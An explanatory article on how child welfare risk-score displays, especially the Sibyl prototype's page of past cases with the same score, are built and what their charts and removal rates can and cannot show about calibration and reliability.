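# Risk score displays that show the factors and outcomes of past cases

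## Risk scores and the past cases behind them

A predictive risk score is a number that ranks cases by how likely some event is, according to a statistical model built from past cases. Doctors use such models to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease, or the chance that a tumor is malignant. Some child protection agencies use them when deciding which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Often the decision-maker sees only the number. Some displays also show what the people in past cases with the same score were like and how often the predicted event followed. The best documented example is a page of Sibyl, a prototype that researchers designed with child welfare screeners in Colorado.

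Some child welfare agencies also use scores of this kind every working day. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced one in 2016, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) lists Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties (Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas) among the places that have followed.

### The screening decision

American child protection agencies respond to about four million calls a year. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial of a risk score in one large Colorado county and describes how the county handles calls. About three quarters of the reports come from people legally required to report their suspicions, such as school staff, police officers and doctors. A hotline worker writes down the allegation, and most reports then go to a team of about five social workers that meets the next weekday morning. One member looks up records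 while another types notes on the allegation, the family's history with the agency and any contact with the criminal justice system. The team either screens the family in, which sends an investigator to the home, or screens it out. A screened-out family may get an offer of voluntary services, but it often never learns that anyone reported it.

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) watched screeners at work in a Colorado county and found that a team spends five to ten minutes on a case. Team members spend most of that time reading the details, then discuss the case for one or two minutes before deciding. They weigh "risk factors", such as an adult's criminal record, against "protective factors", such as a trusted adult in the child's life. Wrongly screening out a report can leave a child with continuing abuse, while wrongly screening one in puts a family through a distressing investigation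 that can also harm the parents' work and standing. Agencies lack the staff to investigate every report, and the county in the trial screened in about 30 percent.

Teams use the risk score at this meeting. In the trial county, a worker, usually the supervisor, looked it up after the team had heard the full allegation read aloud. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* that Douglas County, a wealthy outer suburb of Denver, spent four weeks trying the score both before and after the team's decision. It chose to show the score afterward and let the team reconsider. One worry was that a team that saw a high score first would screen the family in without further thought. The investigators who later visit the family do not get the score in the trial county, Douglas or Allegheny.

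### From past cases to a number between 1 and 20

To build the score in the Douglas County tool, for example, Vaithianathan's team assembled 221,519 records from the Denver area and Larimer County. Each record paired one child with one referral (the agency's word for a report) made between January 2015 and September 2016. It held the factors known at the time of the call and whether the agency removed the child from home within the next two years. After the team took out everything related to race, 460 factors remained, including the ages of the people named on the referral, counts of earlier referrals, past foster placements, benefit records and active court cases.

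The developers fitted the model on about 70 percent of the records and tested it on the remaining 30 percent. They chose a form of logistic regression, which gives each factor a weight, adds up the weighted factors, and converts the total into a probability. A refinement called the LASSO sets many weights to zero, so that only some factors count. A more flexible method, XGBoost, did better on the test records, but Vaithianathan and colleagues preferred the regression because it was easier to deploy and interpret.

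To produce the score that screeners see, the developers sorted the referrals by predicted probability and divided them into twenty equal bands, numbered from 1 for the 5 percent at lowest risk to 20 for the 5 percent at highest risk. They set the cut-offs using data from all of greater Denver. Families in Douglas County tend to be at lower risk than those in greater Denver as a whole, so the county's referrals fall disproportionately in the low bands, and a score of 10 does not mark the middle of its cases.

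Banding also makes the score a rank, so a one-point difference does not always mean the same change in probability. In the trial county, a score of 1 meant a less than 0.5 percent chance of removal within two years, a score of 15 meant 14 percent, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent. The risk more than triples from 15 to 20, and a child who scores 20 is about a hundred times as likely to be removed as one who scores 1.

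The score also does not measure the current allegation, a limit that trainers in both counties went over with staff. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's past involvement with the agency. Grimon and Mills give two cases from the training. If a child has no history but there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, state law requires an investigation, whatever the score. A child with a long history will probably score high, but the team should screen out the report if the new allegation does not meet the state's definition of abuse or neglect.

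### Why the number alone is hard to use

Before building anything, Zytek and her co-authors watched 19 Colorado social workers and supervisors use a risk score that came with no explanation. The participants split into three teams, and each team worked through seven to nine real past referrals with the usual case information and a score from 1 to 20. All three teams had reservations. One said it understood too little about the score's meaning "to know how to accurately use it" and wished it knew how the model had arrived at the number. When a score was lower than that team expected, the members were surprised but did not change their decision. Another team reviewed the family's history again when a score looked too high. MIT News' *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* quotes Zytek as saying that being handed "a number between one and 20" and told to work it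 into the job "can be a bit challenging".

Screeners complained that they did not know what a given score meant in terms of real events, or why a particular child had received it. Printing a probability next to the score should help with the first complaint, though perhaps not much. The tool in the trial county displayed the chance of removal in a corner of the screen, and workers knew that this chance did not rise in even steps, but they appear to have discussed only the 1 to 20 score. On the second complaint, they knew the model's inputs but received no explanation of why a score was high or low.

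### Three ways to show the past

A display can show three kinds of information from past cases. A factor distribution shows how the values of a factor are spread within the same-score group, which is everyone to whom the model gives a particular score. For example, it might show how many of the children who score 15 are infants, or how many earlier referrals they have. The outcome rate is the share of the same-score group whom the agency later removed. A similar-case display ignores the score, finds individual past cases whose factor values resemble those of the current child, and shows what happened in each. Sibyl's designers drew up a page that combines the factor distribution with the outcome rate, and a separate page for similar cases.

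People easily confuse cases that have similar risk scores with cases that have similar factor values. MIT News described Sibyl's case-comparison page as setting the current case beside past cases "with similar risk scores". But according to Zytek and colleagues, the page selects cases by similar factor values, using a nearest-neighbors search that counts every factor equally. Children can have the same score without resembling one another, and an invented model of the Colorado type shows why.

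Suppose a model starts every child at a total of −4.0. It adds 1.5 if the child is under a year old, 0.7 if a parent spent time in foster care as a child, 0.3 for each earlier referral, and 0.7 if there is an active court case. An infant with no earlier referrals whose mother grew up in foster care has a total of −4.0 + 1.5 + 0.7 = −1.8. A boy of thirteen with five earlier referrals and an active court case has the same total, because his referrals add 1.5 and the court case adds 0.7. Logistic regression converts a total *t* into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), which is 14 percent for both children. In the trial county, both would have scored 15, although they have no risk factor in common.

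For the infant, a factor distribution would show that cases with her score range in age from babies to teenagers. The outcome rate would be a single percentage for that whole group. A similar-case display would leave out the thirteen-year-old and show other infants with thin histories, whose scores could well differ from hers. For example, an infant who matches her in everything except the mother's time in foster care has a total of −2.5 and a probability of about 8 percent, which gives a lower score. Each display answers a different reasonable question about the infant, and the answers can suggest different conclusions.

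### Right on average, or right for this case

Someone who sees that 14 percent of the children with a score of 15 were later removed may take this as evidence that the score is reliable. Statisticians divide reliability into at least two properties, discrimination and calibration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines discrimination as the extent to which a model gives higher probabilities to people who have the event than to people who do not. Calibration is the extent to which the probabilities match the proportions later observed.

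The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child whom the agency later removed above a randomly chosen child whom it did not. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. The model in the Colorado trial had an AUC of 0.76, so it would order about three in four such pairs correctly. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, it does not measure whether the probabilities themselves make sense. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model for ovarian cancer. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, even a woman at extremely high risk would look safe, but the AUC would stay the same.

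Real models can also have similar AUCs but differ in calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on two million patients. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but the Framingham model overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20 percent, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would be treated under QRISK2 and 206 under the Framingham model.

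The same 2019 paper distinguishes four degrees of calibration, including moderate and strong. Moderate calibration means that among patients with an estimated risk of 10 percent, about 10 in 100 have the event. Strong calibration, which the paper calls a "utopic goal", means that the estimate matches the observed proportion for every possible combination of factor values. The outcome rate for a group with the same score can provide evidence of moderate calibration, but not of strong calibration. Suppose that 200 children score 15, half of them like the infant above and half like the thirteen-year-old. If the agency later removes 20 of the infants and 8 of the teenagers, the group's rate is 28 in 200, exactly the predicted 14 percent, even though the score is too low for the infants and too high for the teenagers.

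Someone who asks whether a risk score is reliable may want to know whether the outcome occurs at the stated rate among people with similar scores, which past cases can answer. They may also want to know whether the score is right about this child, which is much harder to establish. One reason is chance, since two people with identical factor values can have different outcomes without either prediction being faulty. A deeper reason, which Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, is that a model's estimate for an individual is the probability of the event in a subgroup with the same factor values. Everyone belongs to an unlimited number of subgroups, so using different factors changes the subgroup and therefore the risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn described in 1866.

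*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) gives a small example in which a method divides six patients, three of whom will have the event, into a high-risk and a low-risk group of three each. A method counts as accurate if two of the three high-risk patients and one of the three low-risk patients have the event. There are three ways to choose the two high-risk patients who will have the event and three ways to choose the one who won't, so nine methods are possible. All nine have the same calibration and discrimination, but each patient is high-risk under some methods and low-risk under others.

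Models also disagree about individuals in real data. Stern cites a comparison of two models of death in intensive care, applied to 11,320 patients. The average difference between their predictions was only 1 percentage point, but for about one patient in five the predictions were more than 20 points apart. Barreñada's team trained 59,400 ovarian cancer models, varying the sample, the modeling choices, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the data, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. Even with 10,000 training cases per model, the middle 95 percent of the estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, while the mean AUC stayed at about 0.92 or 0.93. The spans would probably be narrower in child welfare, because removal is rarer (about 2 percent of the children in the Colorado trial) than malignancy was in that dataset (37 percent).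 But Barreñada and colleagues point out that even a small spread can change decisions if it straddles the cut-off.

Neither paper concludes that such models are useless. Barreñada's team holds that benefit across a population is enough to justify using a model, provided the model informs the decision and does not dictate it. Stern argues that disagreement between valid models only slightly weakens the case for using them to allocate resources, but weakens the case for using them in one patient's care more. This distinction is hard to apply to child welfare screening, where the agency is rationing a limited number of investigations and the team is deciding about one family.

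## How a display of past cases with the same score is built

The user picks a risk score on Sibyl's Factor Distributions page. For past cases with that score, the page shows the percentage of children whom the agency removed from home and a small chart of the values for each factor. Zytek and colleagues drew the page as a mock-up, showed it to the Colorado screeners for comments, and then included it in the working prototype.

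The designers had two aims, both of which came out of sessions in which screeners had struggled with an unexplained score. They wanted to build trust in the model by showing how well it had performed on past cases, and to make the score's meaning clearer by relating it to a tangible outcome, removal from home. The removal percentage contributes most to both aims. A screener who learns that the agency removed 22 of every 100 children with a score of 17 understands that score better than one who knows only that the scale stops at 20. The factor charts serve the aims less directly, because they describe the children who received a score but don't provide evidence that the score is right.

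Sibyl puts the page of past cases under the heading "About Model", beside a page that ranks the factors by their importance to the model as a whole. A user can look up past cases for any score, not only the current child's. The prototype's main page, Case-Specific Details, lists how much each factor raised or lowered one child's score.

Some tools for people who build models also chart factors, but across a whole dataset. PAIR's *Features Overview*, a guide to a dashboard from a Google research group, describes charts of every feature (factor) in the data and further charts of the model's outputs. Sibyl's page combines factors and outputs by charting the factors only for cases that received a given score.

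The Factor Distributions design seems to have rarely appeared under that name since the 2021 paper, which remains the main account of it. The project page for Sibyl now describes it as a configurable system for any domain. *Systems for Usable Machine Learning* (Zytek, 2025) shows seven screens of this general version, none of them titled Factor Distributions.

### From case records to percentages

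Building the display requires only sorting and counting, with no new modeling. The builder starts with past cases whose outcomes the agency knows and runs the same version of the model on all of them, including cases from before the agency had a score. For a chosen score, the builder keeps only the cases that received it and calculates their outcome rate. The builder then summarizes the values of each factor separately within that group.

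Suppose that 200 children in past cases had a score of 17 and that the agency removed 44 of them within two years. The outcome rate is 44/200, or 22 percent. Of the 200 children, 130 (65 percent) had at least one earlier referral. The 200 children are aged 0 to 17 and fall into four age bands.

| Age | Children | Share of group | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 30 | 15% | 30 |
| 1 to 3 | 50 | 25% | 80 |
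| 4 to 9 | 70 | 35% | 150 |
| 10 to 17 | 50 | 25% | 200 |

For a numeric factor the builder also needs the quartiles, which cut the group into four equal parts. Imagine the 200 children in a line from youngest to oldest. The first quartile is the age of the 50th child and the third quartile is the age of the 150th. According to the running total, the 50th child is somewhere between 1 and 3; say that this child is 2. The 150th child is the oldest in the band from 4 to 9, so say 9. (Some statistics software averages neighboring values and would give a slightly different figure.)

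The counting involves a few decisions that a user of the page won't see. A referral from last spring can't yet count toward the 22 percent, because the two years aren't over and the agency may still remove the child. Another decision is whether to count referrals or children. In data like Douglas County's, which has a separate record for each referral, a child reported four times would count four times.

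The rate also depends on which children are in the denominator. Zytek describes the score as the likelihood of removal "if they are investigated", but the agency investigates only some of the children it scores. If it had investigated 150 of the 200 children with the score, and all 44 removals came from those 150, the rate would be 22 percent of all children with the score and 29 percent of those investigated. The 2021 paper describes the figure as the percentage of children with the score who were removed, which suggests that the denominator is all children with the score but doesn't quite settle it.

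To protect privacy, the researchers used data on artificial children instead of real cases in the user studies. They generated this data with a program that had learned the patterns in the county's records. The data was good enough to test whether people understood the charts, but it couldn't give participants real evidence of how the model had done in the past, which was one of the page's two aims.

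### The three chart designs

A binary factor has two possible values, such as having or not having an earlier referral. Sibyl draws it as a progress bar, filled to the share of the group for whom the factor is true. For the 200 children, the bar for earlier referrals would be 65 percent full.

For a single yes-or-no factor, the share of cases with that factor is a complete summary if the reader also knows the size of the group. If 65 percent of 200 children had an earlier referral, then 130 had one and 70 did not. Without the group size, the same bar could stand for 13 children out of 20. Likewise, an outcome rate of 22 percent could mean 44 removals among 200 children or 2 among 9. Zytek and colleagues mention no count of cases when they describe the page, but one would be easy to add. It would matter most in a place like Douglas County, where relatively few families reach the high scores.

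The bar also can't show differences that the factor doesn't record. A child with one earlier referral and a child with twelve both count as "yes", so the chart doesn't distinguish them. Showing the difference requires a numeric factor, such as the number of earlier referrals.

Sibyl draws each numeric factor as a box-and-whiskers plot. The box covers the middle half of the group's values, from the first quartile to the third, and the whiskers are lines that extend to the group's lowest and highest values. The plot also gives the lowest and highest values among all cases, whatever their score. In the example, the box for age runs from 2 to 9 and the whiskers from 0 to 17.

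The box shows at a glance that half of these children are between about 2 and 9 years old, a quarter are younger, and a quarter are older. The whiskers add almost nothing here, because any large group of referred children probably includes a newborn and a 17-year-old, so the whiskers for age would look much the same at every score. The end of each whisker also depends on a single child, and the two ends tend to be further apart in larger groups.

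For other factors, scaling the chart to the global maximum can make it hard to read. For example, 70 of the 200 children in the same group have no earlier referrals. That is more than a quarter of them, so the first quartile is 0. Suppose the third quartile is 5, the group's maximum is 14, and one family elsewhere in the data has 40 referrals. If the chart's scale has to reach 40, the box takes up only an eighth of the width and most of the chart is blank.

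A box plot also doesn't show the shape of the distribution. If the 100 children between the quartiles were half 2-year-olds and half 9-year-olds, the box would be the same as if their ages were spread evenly from 2 to 9. Box plots usually mark the median, the middle child's value, but the description of Sibyl's plot lists only the group's minimum, first quartile, third quartile and maximum. Without a median, two groups can have the same box from 2 to 9 even though at least half the children are 3 or under in one and at least half are 8 or over in the other. That is a large difference for a screener considering which children can ask for help.

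For categorical factors, which have several named values, Sibyl uses a single bar cut into segments. The four age bands would make segments of 15, 25, 35 and 25 percent, and a user who moves the pointer over a segment sees the category and its percentage. The chart shows the share of every category but not the differences within one, so a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old look alike. Because the details appear only under the pointer, they are harder to check in a team meeting, where one person holds the mouse, and would be missing from a printed page.

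A display can show age as a box plot or a segmented bar, and the choice affects what a reader notices. The segmented bar makes it obvious that 30 of the children are under one year old, which the box plot doesn't show. This matters because screeners regard very young children as more vulnerable. But someone has to choose the bar's age boundaries, and a child who turns 4 will move to another segment without having changed much.

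### One factor at a time

Because each chart covers a single factor, the page does not show which factors occur together. In the example, it would look the same whether all 70 children aged 4 to 9 had an earlier referral or none did. If none did, the 130 earlier referrals would belong to the other 130 children, and the bar would still be 65 percent full. A screener might picture a typical child with a score of 17 as a five-year-old with an earlier referral, even though the group may include no such child.

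The charts also don't show how the factors relate to the outcome, because the page gives one removal percentage and one distribution per factor, all for the whole group of 200 children. The 44 children whom the agency removed could all be among the 130 with an earlier referral, or all among the 70 without one. The removal rate would be 34 percent for the 130 and zero for everyone else in the first case, and 63 percent for the 70 and zero for everyone else in the second. Both cases are extreme, but the page is compatible with either. A designer could narrow down the possibilities by drawing each chart twice, once for the children whom the agency removed and once for the rest, but this would double the number of charts.

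The charts also don't show how the model uses a factor. Suppose the model gives no weight to whether a child has changed schools. Children with long agency histories may still have changed schools more often than others, and long histories raise the score. The bar for school changes at a score of 17 could then be unusually full, and a reader could easily conclude that school changes raise the score. Readers can check this on the Case-Specific Details page, which reports contributions to the score.

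### Choosing and merging factors

The first version of Sibyl listed all of the Colorado model's more than 400 factors, including the many with little or no weight. Looking at 400 distribution charts for one second each would take almost seven minutes, about as long as a team spends on a whole case. One participant asked to see only "the material risk and protective factors." The designers cut the default list to ten, with an option to show more.

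On a page about one child, the software can pick the ten factors that changed that child's score the most. A page about a whole group needs another rule. One option is to use the ranking from Sibyl's Factor Importance page, for which the software shuffles one factor's values among the cases and measures how much worse the model then performs. Another is to pick the factors on which children with a score of 17 differ most from other children. The two lists would probably overlap, but the second could include factors that differ between groups without affecting the score, like the school changes above.

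Even a short list of factors can repeat the same information several times. A regression needs numbers, so it can't use a word such as "toddler" directly. Developers instead use one-hot encoding, which replaces one categorical factor with several yes-or-no factors, exactly one of which is true for each child. The Colorado model included the child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no factors, such as "child is less than 1 year old" and "child is between the ages of 1 and 3". If Sibyl charted each of these factors separately, the ages of the 200 children would take up one box plot and four progress bars, and the reader would have to work out that the four bars belong together.

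Participants found such overlapping factors confusing elsewhere in the prototype. An age band could contribute a lot to a child's score while age in years contributed nothing, which looked like a contradiction. On the Sandbox page, where users can change a child's factors and see how the score changes, one participant was unsure whether changing one factor would automatically change the related ones. Zytek and colleagues merged each set of yes-or-no factors into one categorical factor and added up their contributions. *Pyreal* (2023) describes later software that automates this step, using the same component to one-hot encode the data and to undo the encoding when it prepares an explanation.

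Merging age bands in a distribution chart is easy because every child belongs to exactly one band, so the shares can sit end to end in a bar that adds up to 100 percent. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, suggest reducing the overload by summing closely related counts, such as referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse. But a child can have more than one kind of referral, so these shares can't be added. If 40 percent of a group have an earlier referral for physical abuse and 30 percent have one for emotional abuse, the share with at least one of the two could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. The quartiles of the separate counts can't be added either. The builder has to go back to the records, compute the total for each child, and draw a new chart from those totals.

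The 2022 paper also recommends dividing numeric factors into ranges that mean something to the user. Screeners often relied on age categories that followed child development, such as infant, toddler and teenager. Three equal bands of six years would put a newborn in the same segment as a five-year-old. If the model gives extra weight to children under one, a chart with those bands would hide what raised the score. Zytek warns in her thesis that binning and combining factors can conceal patterns the model uses, and that someone could do this on purpose. In her example, the developer of a model that predicts reoffending folds race into a broad factor named "socioeconomic factors" to hide the model's unfair use of race.

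### From "true" and "false" to statements

The first version of Sibyl showed each binary factor as a description followed by "True" or "False". This matched the model's logic, but screeners had trouble with it. One found the format hard to interpret and asked for a statement such as "no perpetrator named". The designers rewrote the display to make only true statements about the child, so "child has siblings: False" became "child does not have siblings". They also changed how it showed categories, replacing "gender is male: TRUE" with "gender: MALE".

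This solution works for one child, about whom a statement is either true or false, but only partly for a group, where it is true of some children and false of others. The designer has to choose whether to chart the children who have the factor or those who don't. From the same 200 records, "has an earlier referral" gives a bar that is 65 percent full, and "has no earlier referral" gives one that is 35 percent full. If some bars show how many children have a problem and others show how many don't, readers can't compare their lengths at a glance. A sensible rule might be to chart the presence of whatever the factor names, but then the group page and the individual child's page will sometimes word the same factor in opposite ways.

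Plainly worded factors can still be hard to interpret. In the user study, the Case-Specific Details page showed the factor "2 parents have missing date-of-birth" as lowering a child's risk considerably. A screener understood the words but "can't imagine" that the factor was protective. An agency may hold fewer details about families it has seldom dealt with, so a missing date may indicate a short history with the agency. Zytek and colleagues don't test this explanation. A distribution page would show the factor as an ordinary progress bar of how often both dates are missing at a given score, which would give a reader even less help in interpreting it.

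### Missing values

In that example the gap in the records was itself a factor. More often, a gap is a value that nobody entered, and the builder must decide how to handle it. Suppose that the agency has no age on file for the fathers of 40 of the 200 children, and that 48 of the other 160 fathers are under 25. The share of young fathers is 48/160, or 30 percent, if the builder leaves out the gaps, and 48/200, or 24 percent, if the builder counts everyone. With a segmented bar, the builder can avoid this choice by giving "unknown" its own segment of 20 percent, which is the most informative of the three options. A box plot can't show unknown values, so it would need a note with the number of children it leaves out.

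The builder could also fill the gaps, which statisticians call imputation. Many models can't run with missing values, so their developers often put in an average or some other estimate. That may be fine for computing a score, but it distorts a display of past cases. Suppose the known fathers have a median age of 33, and the developers enter 33 for the 40 unknown ones. This adds 40 people to the middle of the age range. The first quartile moves from the 40th youngest known father to the 50th, the third quartile moves from the 120th to the 110th, and the box shrinks toward 33. Fathers in this group then look more alike on the chart than they do in the records.

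Readers get confused by filled-in data when the display doesn't mark it. In a satellite monitoring project that Zytek and colleagues describe in the 2022 paper, the charts drew real and filled-in values the same way, and the specialists who used them asked to know which were real. There is, if anything, a stronger reason to mark filled-in values on a page about past cases, since the page is meant to show what happened.

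### Compared with whom?

The progress bar shows that 65 percent of the children with a score of 17 have an earlier referral, but it doesn't show how common earlier referrals are among all referred children. If 64 percent of all referred children have one, the factor hardly distinguishes the children with a score of 17. If 30 percent do, earlier referrals are more than twice as common in this group as among referred children overall.

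In the published description of the page, the only reference to all cases is the global minimum and maximum on the box plots. For age these are 0 and 17, the same as the group's own, so they don't show whether the group is young or old. Quartiles for all children would be more useful. If those were 4 and 12, a reader could see that children with a score of 17, whose quartiles are 2 and 9, tend to be younger than the rest. A small mark at 30 percent on the progress bar, or a second segmented bar for all children beneath the first, would allow the same comparison for the other factors. The Case-Specific Details page already makes this kind of comparison. It measures contributions against the average child, so having fewer past referrals than the average referred child can lower a child's score.

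A designer could instead mark the current child on each chart, perhaps with a dot. The description of Sibyl's page doesn't mention such a dot, and since the page belongs to "About Model", there may be no current child to mark. People in a screening meeting would naturally want one, but they could mistake a dot outside the box for a sign that the child doesn't belong in the group and that the score must be wrong. The box is drawn so that about half of the group lies outside it on any numeric factor. If five such factors were unrelated to one another, only about 1 child in 32 would be inside all five boxes, so nearly every child would look unusual on at least one factor. A six-month-old with a score of 17 would fall outside the age box, which runs from 2 to 9 years, but 30 of the 200 children in the group are also infants.

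## What the displayed numbers can and cannot show about reliability

Zytek and colleagues expected the Factor Distributions page to build trust because it "shows how well the model performed on past cases". The factor charts can't support this claim because they don't use outcomes. An agency could draw them on the day it installed a model, two years before it knew which children it would remove. They would look just as orderly if the model ranked families by something unrelated to risk. The removal percentage does depend on outcomes. Removal records have biases, but even with perfect records the percentage would support only part of the claim.

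### Reading a factor chart backward

In the example of 200 children with a score of 17, 65 percent had an earlier referral. It is easy to conclude that a child with an earlier referral will probably score about 17, but this reads the chart backward. The chart gives the share of children with the score who have the factor, or P(factor | score), where the vertical line means "given". The conclusion is about P(score | factor), the share of children with the factor who get the score. Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability theory, converts one into the other:

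P(score | factor) = P(factor | score) × P(score) / P(factor)

P(score) is the share of all cases that receive the score, which is 5 percent if the twenty bands hold equal numbers of cases. P(factor) is the factor's base rate, the share of all cases that have it. Suppose 60 percent of all referred children have an earlier referral. The formula gives 0.65 × 0.05 / 0.60 = 0.054, so a child with an earlier referral has a 5.4 percent chance of scoring 17. A child picked at random has a 5 percent chance, so knowing about the earlier referral hardly helps predict whether a child scores 17.

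A nearly empty bar can be far more informative. Suppose the county runs a small support program, and children in the program make up 10 percent of the children who score 17 but only 1 percent of all referred children. If 5 percent of all referred children score 17, then half of the children in the program do (0.10 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 0.50).

In whole numbers, the same calculation starts with 4,000 past cases, 200 at each score. Of the 2,400 children with an earlier referral, 130 score 17. Of the 40 children in the support program, 20 score 17. The page would show the 130 and the 20 as bars that are 65 and 10 percent full, but it would not show the totals of 2,400 and 40. A mark on each bar for the factor's share of all cases would supply that information.

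The 5 percent figure is also reliable only in the area whose referrals the developers used to set the score bands. Douglas County uses cut-offs from greater Denver, so its referrals don't divide evenly among the twenty scores. If only 2 percent of a county's referrals scored 17 and the other figures stayed the same, the two chances would fall to 2.2 percent and 20 percent.

### A factor's share, its weight and its effect

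Even the 50 percent does not measure the support program's weight in the model. The program could be common at a score and still have no weight, like the school changes in the earlier example. If the program accepts only families with an active court case, and the model already counts the court case, the LASSO may set the program's own weight to zero, even though half of the children in the program would still score 17.

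Conversely, a factor can have a large weight even though a case with that factor may have only a small chance of getting any particular score. In the invented model in which being under a year old adds 1.5 to a child's total, infants are spread over many scores. An infant with no other risk factor has an 8 percent chance of removal, while an infant with five earlier referrals and an active court case has a 43 percent chance.

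Sibyl's Case-Specific Details page comes closer to showing what a factor does in the model. It uses SHAP, a method from game theory that takes the difference between one child's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the factors. In a regression whose factors are independent, a factor's contribution is its weight times the difference between the child's value and the average value. If 60 percent of children have a yes-or-no factor with a weight of 1.5, the factor contributes 1.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.6 to the total of a child who has it and 1.5 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.9 to the total of a child who doesn't. The calculation doesn't use the share of children with a score of 17 who have the factor.

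Zytek and colleagues point out that the developers did not train the Colorado model on causal relationships, so its weights and distributions don't show how changing a family's circumstances would affect the outcome. The support program might well keep families together, but its families would still have high scores, and probably more removals than average, because they were already in court when they entered it. A county that closed the program because its families cluster at a score of 17 could remove more children as a result.

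### One rate defines a score, twenty rates rank

The removal percentage cannot show whether the model is calibrated, because a score of 17 is not a predicted percentage that can be compared with the result. If the model had predicted a 22 percent removal rate for the group, the 44 removals among 200 children would have matched it exactly. If the agency had instead removed 9 percent of these children, or 60 percent, the page would have displayed that figure, and screeners would have learned a different meaning for a score of 17 without any reason to think that the model had failed.

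Readers can still use the percentage to interpret the score. To let them test the model's predictions, the builder would need to print the average predicted probability for the group next to the observed rate. A prediction of 35 percent beside an observed rate of 22 percent would show that the model overestimates risk at this score. The tool in the Colorado trial displayed a chance of removal along with the score, and anyone with later records could check that figure. Old records would not provide a test if the developers had used them to calculate it.

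Comparing removal rates across all the scores can show whether children with higher scores are removed more often, which a single rate can't. The table below gives figures for the 4,000 invented cases, with the scores in groups of four to keep it short.

| Scores | Children | Removals | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| 5 to 8 | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| 9 to 12 | 800 | 40 | 5% |
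| 13 to 16 | 800 | 96 | 12% |
| 17 to 20 | 800 | 240 | 30% |

The rates rise at every step, and the table allows a rough calculation of the AUC. Pairing each of the 400 children the agency removed with each of the 3,600 it didn't gives 1.44 million pairs. In about 1.03 million of these, the removed child is in the higher group, and in about 0.25 million the two children are in the same group. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.80.

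If a second county had half as many removals in every row, the AUC would be almost the same, at 0.79, but stated probabilities that were right for the first county would be twice as high as they should be for the second.

Grimon and Mills found that the score in their Colorado county strongly predicted both later involvement with child protection and harm to children. This is fairly good evidence that the score ranks cases by risk, but it doesn't establish that 14 percent is the right figure for a score of 15. Sibyl's page shows the rate for one score at a time, so a user who wants to see the ranking has to look up all twenty rates and remember them. A small chart of all twenty would make the ranking easier to see.

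### Why old cases can flatter a model

A builder who runs the model on every past case will include the ones that the developers used to fit it. The developers fitted the weights to those outcomes, so the model will seem to do better on those cases than it will on new ones. Statisticians call this overfitting when the model has picked up chance patterns in the data along with real ones.

Suppose that 180 of the 200 children with a score of 17 have a true 20 percent chance of removal, and that the agency removed the expected 36. The other 20 share a rare factor that has nothing to do with removal. Their true chance is 10 percent, but by bad luck the agency removed 8 of them. Because of those 8 removals, the model gave the rare factor a weight, which is why these children score 17. On the training data, the page shows 44 removals among 200 children, or 22 percent. Among 200 new children of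 the same kinds, the agency would remove about 36 + 2 = 38, or 19 percent. At the bottom of the scale, the displayed rates are too low, because some children have low scores due to good luck that won't repeat. The displayed rates therefore rise more steeply from 1 to 20 than they should.

Van Calster and colleagues describe the same pattern in medicine, where overfitted models give estimates that are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. They measure it with the calibration slope, which should be 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. One model of coronary artery disease was developed with data from 18 hospitals. When other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the slope was 0.63. If nothing else were wrong, that slope would mean that predicted risks of 20 and 80 percent corresponded to actual risks of about 29 and 71 percent. But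 the model's estimates for these patients were also too high on average. Either fault may not show up in the data used to develop a model, where the average prediction will match the overall event rate anyway.

Developers usually set aside some records for testing, but this can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (2018), by Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, reports two mistakes in the evaluation of the tool that Allegheny County introduced in 2016. The team held out a random 30 percent of the records, and each record covered one child on one referral. Siblings from the same referral could therefore be divided between the training and test records. Siblings tend to have the same outcome, so fitting the model to one child made the other's outcome easier to predict. The team had also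 used all the records to choose the model's 71 factors before setting any aside.

Both mistakes inflated the published performance. With the split corrected, a copy of the model had an AUC of 0.74. A regression that used all of the roughly 800 available factors had an AUC of only 0.70, probably because it overfit. Chouldechova and colleagues maintain that finding the errors earlier would not have changed whether or how the county used the tool. Even if they are right, a page of past cases built from those records would have had the same flaw, and screeners could not have noticed it.

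A fairer page would use only records that played no part in building the model, and would keep each family's records together when splitting the data. Later referrals would be better still, because the mix of calls can change. Chouldechova's team had data from April 2010 to July 2014, and at the end of 2014 Pennsylvania widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse. Referrals rose, and no split of the older records could show how the score would perform on the new mix of calls. Using only the 30 percent of records held out for testing, however, would reduce the 200 children with a score of 17 to about 60.

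### Different risks behind the same percentage

Even an accurate removal rate, calculated from fresh cases, is an average. Suppose that half of the 200 children have a certain factor. In one county, the agency removes 22 of the 100 children who have it and 22 of the 100 who don't. In another, it removes 40 of the 100 who have it and 4 of the 100 who don't. Both pages show a removal rate of 22 percent (44 of 200) and a bar that is half full. A score can have moderate calibration when removal rates differ this much among children with the same score, but it can't have strong calibration.

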